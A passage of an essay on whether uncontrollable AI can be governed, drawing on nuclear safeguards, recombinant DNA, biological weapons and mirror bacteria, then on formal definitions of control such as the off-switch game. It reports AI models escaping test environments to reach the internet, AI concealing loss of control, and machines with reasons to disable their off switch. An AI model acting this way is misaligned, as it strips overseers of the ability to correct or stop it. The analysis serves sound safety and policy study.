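The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required less. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The IAEA now applies these checks, called safeguards, in about 190 states, though Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states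 in 2024* notes that the checks in the five nuclear-weapon states are voluntary and cover only selected facilities.

Inspectors work with a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The IAEA also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts.

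| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

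These figures help determine how often inspectors visit, since inspectors aim to catch a diversion before the material becomes a bomb. A cheat can take a little at a time, falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel or borrow material from another plant on inspection day. Measurement error can also hide a diversion. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, might go missing undetected.

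The threshold is partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. Adopting the lower figure would roughly double the number of inspections at the IAEA, which is already short of money. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, cites an argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Inspectors can live with this disagreement because reaching the threshold does not itself cause an explosion. If the threshold is too high, inspectors raise the alarm late, but other governments may still have time to act.

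Inspectors are better at tracking material that a country has declared than at finding material it has hidden. Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, which they uncovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. In North Korea in 1992, samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market, and gave them up in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States.

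The current case is Iran, which the IAEA's board found in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material, according to the agency report published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the inspectors left. By the agency's last count, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10 to 11 significant quantities. This is consistent with a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, that the uranium could supply up to ten bombs.

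A second war began in February 2026. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports. In November, inspectors still could not say where Iran's stockpile was or what state it was in, but they have not shown that Iran diverted it. Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A government asked to open its AI laboratories to inspectors might fear giving a rival a list of targets.

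Despite these failures, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five might have them by the 1970s. Safeguards are only part of the explanation, since American protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons. Nuclear controls can do a great deal of good even if a few countries evade them, but one uncontrollable AI could be enough to ruin everyone.

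### Where AI is different

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula. Suppose a surprise attack has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate. The attacker loses *I* by attacking, and a further *D* if the enemy retaliates. Attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must exceed about 12 when the attack has a 90% chance of working, but 910 when it has a 10% chance. Hiding missiles in submarines lowers π, so attacking first no longer seems to make sense.

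The paper finds no such protection in a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. A leader that kept control of its AI would be too powerful for anyone to punish, and one that lost control would ruin its rivals along with itself. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney draw much the same contrast as Hunter Ash between nuclear weapons, which are inert and very unlikely to launch themselves, and an AI, which might escape its owner's control.

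The danger that an uncontrollable AI poses to its own builder could in principle deter better than any missile, because it would not depend on an enemy's willingness to retaliate. But the builder has to believe in the danger. Soviet leaders could count American missiles, while an AI developer has only disputed estimates of whether its AI will escape.

AI is also harder to keep track of. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched, and the thief can make as many more copies as they can store. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a company cannot recall weights once it has published them.

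A nuclear test is unmistakable, and North Korea's first registered on seismographs around the world. Loss of control over an AI might not be visible at all, particularly if the AI benefited from hiding it. According to a Foreign Affairs analysis summarised by Digi24, AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make the danger undeniable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that advanced models escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The incidents caused concern in Washington but no large-scale harm, and according to the analysis, they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

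The comparison with nuclear material holds better for the equipment used to build AI. The most capable models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use enormous amounts of power. *AI coöperation is more possible than you think* (423175, 2022) argues that the expense limits the builders to states and large companies, which answer to voters, regulators or shareholders. It suggests model size as a possible limit, because an outsider with no technical knowledge can ask how big a model is. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with fissile material because both are physical goods that a government can track.

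### An agency like the IAEA

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for superintelligence. The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and exempt smaller ones. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. Companies could start by following some of its rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

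Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers such an agency unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Under OpenAI's proposal, inspectors could partly address this by tracking computing power and energy use, which are much harder to copy than software. But the same post says the cost of building superintelligence falls every year. Physics sets a minimum on how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum on the computing power a dangerous AI needs, so any limit on computing power might need regular tightening.

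Inspectors at the agency OpenAI proposed would also have a harder job than the IAEA's, who mainly check whether material is missing or a plant is hidden. The AI inspectors would have to judge whether a system was safe, and there is no agreed test for that. A defender of the proposal could reply that the significant quantity is also a rough convention and has still been useful. That reply works if the AI threshold leaves plenty of room for error, as the nuclear one usually does.

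Politics may be the bigger obstacle. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest military powers keep their nuclear weapons and concentrated on restricting everyone else. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are both among those powers. An AI agency would therefore have to begin with two countries that have had little experience of compulsory nuclear inspection.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

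*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that rivals won't trust each other. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that might let the rival dominate the world or might escape its control. If each side expects this, neither should try to build one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres.

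The threat of sabotage could change a developer's incentives even if the developer did not fear its own AI. In the worked game with a 5% risk of disaster, building alone is worth 8 and mutual restraint 6. If a sabotaged project leaves its builder with 4, building alone becomes worth less than mutual restraint once sabotage has more than a 50% chance of working. The threat then turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if it is believable and the attack stops the project.

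MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage mostly causes delay. A developer can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that the paper describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that delay is still useful. They add that a state under threat would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods.

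The two sides also disagree about when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney fear "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design their successors. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line, because no rival has taken down the US power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But a power cut is obvious when it happens, whereas a government would need to see inside a rival's companies to know that the rival had automated its research. MIRI points out that MAIM is therefore circular, because it relies on threats to obtain inspections, and a government needs inspections to know when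 to carry out its threats.

An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create this danger anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, since both mean acting before the weapon exists. Since they wrote in September 2025, Iran has gone through another war, and the inspectors still cannot find its uranium. Force may have set the programme back, but it has left outsiders knowing less about what remains.

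*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that this kind of deterrence could buy time for safety research but will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to build. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of the RAND Corporation draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want to make the AI industry more resilient, because a country that can withstand a rival's attack has less reason to panic. But MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable, so protecting them would weaken the threat.

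MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip factories and the large data centres needed to train the most capable models. Outsiders can monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, though the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Lilienthal's advisers made a similar trade-off when they wanted to end national control of uranium mines so that inspectors would not have to guess what each mine was for.

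## Recombinant DNA, biological weapons and mirror bacteria

Biological weapons don't require a mined material like uranium that inspectors could track. A microbe can multiply from a single cell, so inspectors have no significant quantity to count, and a tank that grows bacteria for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine. Biologists and governments have nevertheless agreed to limits on dangerous organisms. In the most recent case, researchers came to oppose creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make.

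### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a gene-splicing method that many other laboratories could copy.

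In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but no violations are known.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed to set a containment level for each kind of experiment according to its risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. Some of the containment would be biological. Sydney Brenner, a geneticist based in Britain, urged his colleagues to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

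The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules in June 1976. The rules graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, a sealed facility for the deadliest germs, and graded bacteria from EK1 to EK3. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 bacteria met the same standard and had also passed independent tests in animals and other settings. A scientist who wanted to clone random pieces of primate DNA could use a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. People who disagreed about how dangerous an experiment was could therefore argue about which grades it required without first settling whether anyone should do it.

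Some scientists thought even this went too far. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that guidelines would become law. Others thought the rules were too weak. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that nobody could recall a new form of life once it had escaped, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. In Ornes' *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), the historian of science Luis Campos calls Asilomar "incredibly messy and human" and says the scientists didn't start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability and leaks.

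The fears faded as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that they were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

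Scientists gave up little during the pause, which lasted about seven months and did not affect most of molecular biology. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and most depended on public grants that they might lose if they broke the agreement. The researchers would also have been the first people infected by any pathogen they created.

Money soon made restraint harder. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The following year, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the clones and started again. The NIH rules did not bind privately funded companies, and Congress debated bills to extend them but passed none. If the scientists had waited until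 1980 to ask for a pause, they would have had to persuade investors as well.

### A ban on weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans agents by purpose instead of listing forbidden microbes. Members promise never to develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that they cannot justify for protective or other peaceful uses. For example, a country may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

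This wording covers organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972. But anyone who found anthrax would still have to determine its owner's purpose. The convention also provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. President Nixon's advisers thought nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent, and they did not want to encourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention, joined it and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and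 other diseases.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed Nixon to end the American programme, found this explanation plausible for years. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the military's role, and Meselson's team then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

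Western governments learned how big the programme was mainly from defectors. One of them, Ken Alibek, had been second in command at Biopreparat. He later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he toured their former sites in December 1991 and found nothing. By then the United States had kept its promise for two decades. In an assurance game, doubt about whether the other side is complying is enough to keep both sides building.

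The norm still had some effect. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Moscow but kept its biological weapons secret, so they could not deter anyone. No government today openly claims to have such weapons. But a government could cheat for years while other members believed it was complying.

Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating harder. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. There was no standing body of inspectors that either side could turn to.

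A ban based on purpose would do even less to stop uncontrollable AI. People who fill a bomb with anthrax know that they are making a weapon, but an AI company could build a system that escapes its control while trying to prevent that. All the leading developers could therefore sign a promise not to build uncontrollable AI on purpose without changing what they do.

### Turning against mirror bacteria

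Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed units in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory, but evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

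In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, other chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few biologists took much notice. According to Ornes, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. No immunologist attended. The foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*), and Chinese and European agencies funded related work.

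Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risks in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping he would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he asked. By early 2024 a larger group, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, was trying to disprove the hypothesis that the danger was real. Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who had been at the Virginia meeting, told Ornes that he started "feeling ill" as he realised where his last twenty years of work might lead.

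That December, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, first consider whether a mirror bacterium could feed itself. It could not digest many of the sugars and amino acids in nature, because they have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* grows well on these alone, so a mirror version should too. Engineers could also give it the genes to digest ordinary glucose.

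Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by shape, using receptors that are themselves handed. To make antibodies, it usually also has to cut the bacteria's proteins into pieces, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in a person, a cow or a wheat plant without any special adaptation to its host.

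Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the single-celled organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few predators. Mirror-image antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's forests and oceans.

Biologists could try the remedy from Asilomar and make the mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues argue that accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and that once such a bacterium existed, someone else could fairly easily remove its safeguards. AI developers have the same problem when they publish a model's weights, because users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

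The signatories admit that their analysis is uncertain, but they cannot rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, and they see few benefits that would justify the risk. They conclude that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the bacteria would be safe. Ireland reports that participants at a conference at Asilomar in February 2025 signed a similar statement. This standard puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, whereas in AI the burden usually falls on those who want to stop.

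Even people who disagree about other dangerous research agree about mirror life. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall have long defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them, but in June 2026 they concluded that creating mirror organisms would fail their risk-benefit test. Wain-Hobson, in *More tedium to call out*, attacks them for defending the virus experiments but welcomes their conclusion about mirror life.

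### How far back to draw the line

The leading dissenter is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. He supports a ban on creating dangerous organisms but objects to restricting the research that might lead to them. Zhu (2025) explains in a comment in *Nature* that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long. The group has also been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, and is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of components, all correctly folded and assembled. Zhu argues that banning early research now would be like banning alternating current long before cities had electricity.

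Zhu also questions the biology. Bacteria are coated in sugars called glycans, which natural organisms make in both left- and right-handed forms, so the immune system might detect a mirror bacterium. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that harm from mirror life ranks at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Esvelt replies that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the main argument. Biologists can test parts of that argument without building a mirror bacterium. Ireland describes computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics worked against mirror targets. The evidence on immunity is less certain.

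The sharpest practical dispute is over mirror ribosomes. Adamala would stop short of building one, because a laboratory that had one could make a living mirror cell fairly directly. Zhu wants to build one because it could speed up the search for new drugs. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and provoke a weaker immune response, and more than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The 2024 warning would allow this research but bar a full set of mirror genes or proteins. It also suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks.

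Zhu would wait until scientists assemble the first self-reproducing, ordinary-handed cell from molecular parts. He expects that governments would still have time to act after that checkpoint, because a mirror version would be much harder to build. Ten months after he wrote this, Adamala's own team announced a synthetic cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. The cell cannot make its own ribosomes and dies unless it is regularly supplied with them, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*. Whether it meets Zhu's checkpoint depends on how much help a cell can receive and still count as reproducing itself.

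Researchers at RAND doubt that checkpoints would help, because they expect few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They urge the United States to work openly with China, because secrecy or a Western bloc could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They warn that some people might still try to build mirror life because they reject the science or imagine that they could control it as a weapon.

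When mirror life could be created is also uncertain. The 2024 warning put it at least a decade away, and most estimates still fall between one and three decades. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that it may now come sooner, partly because AI is speeding up biology. The article also mentions a second possible route, in which someone converts a natural cell into a mirror cell piece by piece. George Church, one of the 38 signatories, runs a laboratory that has altered ordinary cells to build proteins from non-standard amino acids, which might help with this conversion.

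Scientists have since met in Paris, Manchester, Washington and, in September 2026, Singapore. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks from mirror molecules low and those from self-replicating mirror organisms "extraordinarily high". It called for a global forum to agree on red lines. Several private foundations have said they will not fund work that leads to mirror organisms.

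In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for research that makes germs more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. This is the strongest government action on mirror life so far. Researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. According to another footnote, stopping privately funded research would take a new law. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that American microbiologists complained that the policy as a whole was too broad and would hamper work on infectious diseases, but their objection was not about mirror life.

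No binding global ban exists, and scientists still disagree about which research leading towards a living mirror cell should be off limits. They agree much more widely that nobody should make the cell itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now hold this view, and the warning's signatories do not believe that anyone is currently trying to make one.

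### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Named kinds of experiment | Germs and toxins kept for hostile use | A living cell made of mirror molecules | A system people cannot correct, with no agreed test |
| Commercial value | Small, but soon large | Almost none | Little beyond that of mirror molecules | Potentially enormous, if its makers expect to control it |
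| Possible builders | A small number of laboratories | Many governments | Few today, more as costs fall | A handful of rich companies, with others behind |
| Warning time | Almost none, since the method existed | None, since the weapons existed | Probably a decade or more | Disputed, perhaps only a few years |
| Are partial versions useful? | Yes | Yes, for vaccines and defence | Yes, as medicines | Yes, and each stronger model usually earns more |

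Mirror bacteria are the closest precedent because researchers gave up something they wanted before anyone had made it. They sacrificed little, since a mirror cell offers very little that mirror molecules don't. In the worked game, building alone was worth 10 and mutual restraint 6, so restraint became the better choice at a 10% chance of disaster. If building a mirror cell alone were worth 6.1, a 0.3% chance would be enough. A laboratory whose rival built one first would also lose almost nothing, so it would have little reason to build one just because a rival might. By contrast, an AI company that gave up its most powerful future models would be giving up most of what its investors are paying for.

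The timing also helped, because no company sells mirror bacteria. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of a UN research centre, observes in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets depend on them. When Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody sold anything like today's AI, but by the time governments took the idea seriously, several of the world's most valuable companies depended on making AI more capable.

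AI is easier to control than biology in one respect, because its leading developers are few and need huge numbers of chips. Biological knowledge spreads more easily. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports Church as saying that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work on mirror life. If someone released mirror bacteria, other people might not notice at first, although *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that there may now be a way to detect them.

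The hardest feature to reproduce for AI is the clear gap between what is useful and what is forbidden. A mirror protein can be a good medicine, but it cannot copy itself or, in any quantity, turn into a bacterium. Biologists can disagree about mirror ribosomes and still agree that a mirror cell that reproduces on its own should be forbidden. AI has no known threshold equivalent to reproduction. The skills that make a model useful, such as planning, writing code and working for days without supervision, are also those it would need to resist being stopped, and they improve a little with each release.

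## Theoretical definitions of controllability

Biologists can say exactly what they want to forbid: a mirror cell that reproduces. AI theorists have tried to define control as precisely, but most of their definitions either rule out every powerful system or depend on facts that nobody can observe. An agreement also needs a definition that a Chinese inspector and an American company could each apply to the same model and reach the same answer.

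### Can one program tell whether another is harmful?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) used this result to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence.

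"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a machine containable if people have a method that blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm someone, and lets it act otherwise. The method needs a checker that can always correctly determine whether running any given program on any given input will cause harm.

Suppose such a checker exists. For any program T, someone could build a larger program that runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people. The larger program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker's result for it would also show whether T finishes. If T searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, for example, that result would settle the conjecture. Since this works for any T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved to be impossible, so no such checker can exist.

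Under a related result, Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. The article's own comparison, the "busy beaver", is an example. A busy beaver is the simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people have found the one for programs with five internal states. In 2016 the record was 4,098 symbols, and about 40 rival programs behaved too irregularly for anyone to prove that they never stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all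 the remaining cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof.

People could also refuse to run anything they can't check. A cautious checker would return one of three answers (harmless, harmful or don't know) and block any program it couldn't prove harmless. It would block many harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition excludes this solution because it requires the method to allow every harmless program.

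They reply that engineers can verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence that could help with epidemics or poverty would need to run any kind of program and take in information about the whole world. This objection is serious, but it rests on the current limits of verification and not on the theorem, and nobody has proved that a very useful AI must be impossible to verify.

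A bigger difficulty is defining what to prove. Railway engineers can require that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track, but harm by an AI is harder to define. In the theorem, it is a single labelled instruction, but a real AI would do harm through emails, purchases and computer code that would be innocent in other circumstances.

Being unable to predict a program is also different from being unable to stop it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that billions of programs already run without any proof of safety. People can switch nearly all of them off, and von Wendt's definition of uncontrollable AI concerns the loss of that ability.

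### What counts as following an order?

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car brakes immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to a gym because it has concluded that they need exercise.

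Yampolskiy argues that none of these kinds of control gives people complete control and complete safety at once. A car that obeys literally can kill its passenger, while a car that always decides what is best for the passenger takes away their control. The two kinds in between give up some of each. He also uses a paradox to show that even literal obedience can't be total: if someone orders an AI to disobey, it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI".

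The paradox proves less than Yampolskiy needs, since nobody could obey a contradictory order, and a company doesn't need an AI that can, as long as the AI obeys an order to stop. Much of the rest of his argument depends on his demand for 100% certainty, which he defends by arguing that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. But Compton was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and a treaty that treated that risk like a 50% one would be of little use. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. He expects control to shrink as capability grows, but this doesn't settle how capable an AI can be before control becomes too weak.

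His point about malicious users is harder to answer. A terrorist can use an AI that obeys everyone, and if the AI refuses terrorists, someone other than the user has decided whom it should obey. A definition of "under human control" must therefore specify which humans. If an American military AI obeyed every order from the US government, that government would consider it under control, but the Chinese government could not stop it.

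People can also agree that control has failed but disagree about how. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a disastrous rocket launch on a cold morning. Someone who thinks the launch was a reasonable goal will blame a rubber seal that couldn't cope with the cold, while someone who thinks it was reckless will blame the goal itself.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses Yampolskiy's categories to define loss of control as a failure of either implicit or aligned control. It leaves out explicit control because it is unsafe, and delegated control because people have already given up command. But whether implicit or aligned control has failed depends on what the person meant. If the passenger felt ill and wanted to get out immediately, the car that drove on to the rest stop failed, though the manufacturer could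 reply that the rest stop was a sensible guess.

### Would the AI let people switch it off?

In 1951 Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". An off switch may not avoid this argument about intentions, however, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to disable the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been turned off.

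In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) look for a design without this incentive. They imagine a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and give the person a chance to press the off switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers and the person never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and presses the off switch when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 on average. The robot therefore does better by not disabling its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the person is perfectly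 rational and the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10*e*. Deferring is then better than acting only if *e* is below 40%.

The limit gets stricter as the robot grows more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that the person is wrong less often than the robot would be by acting.

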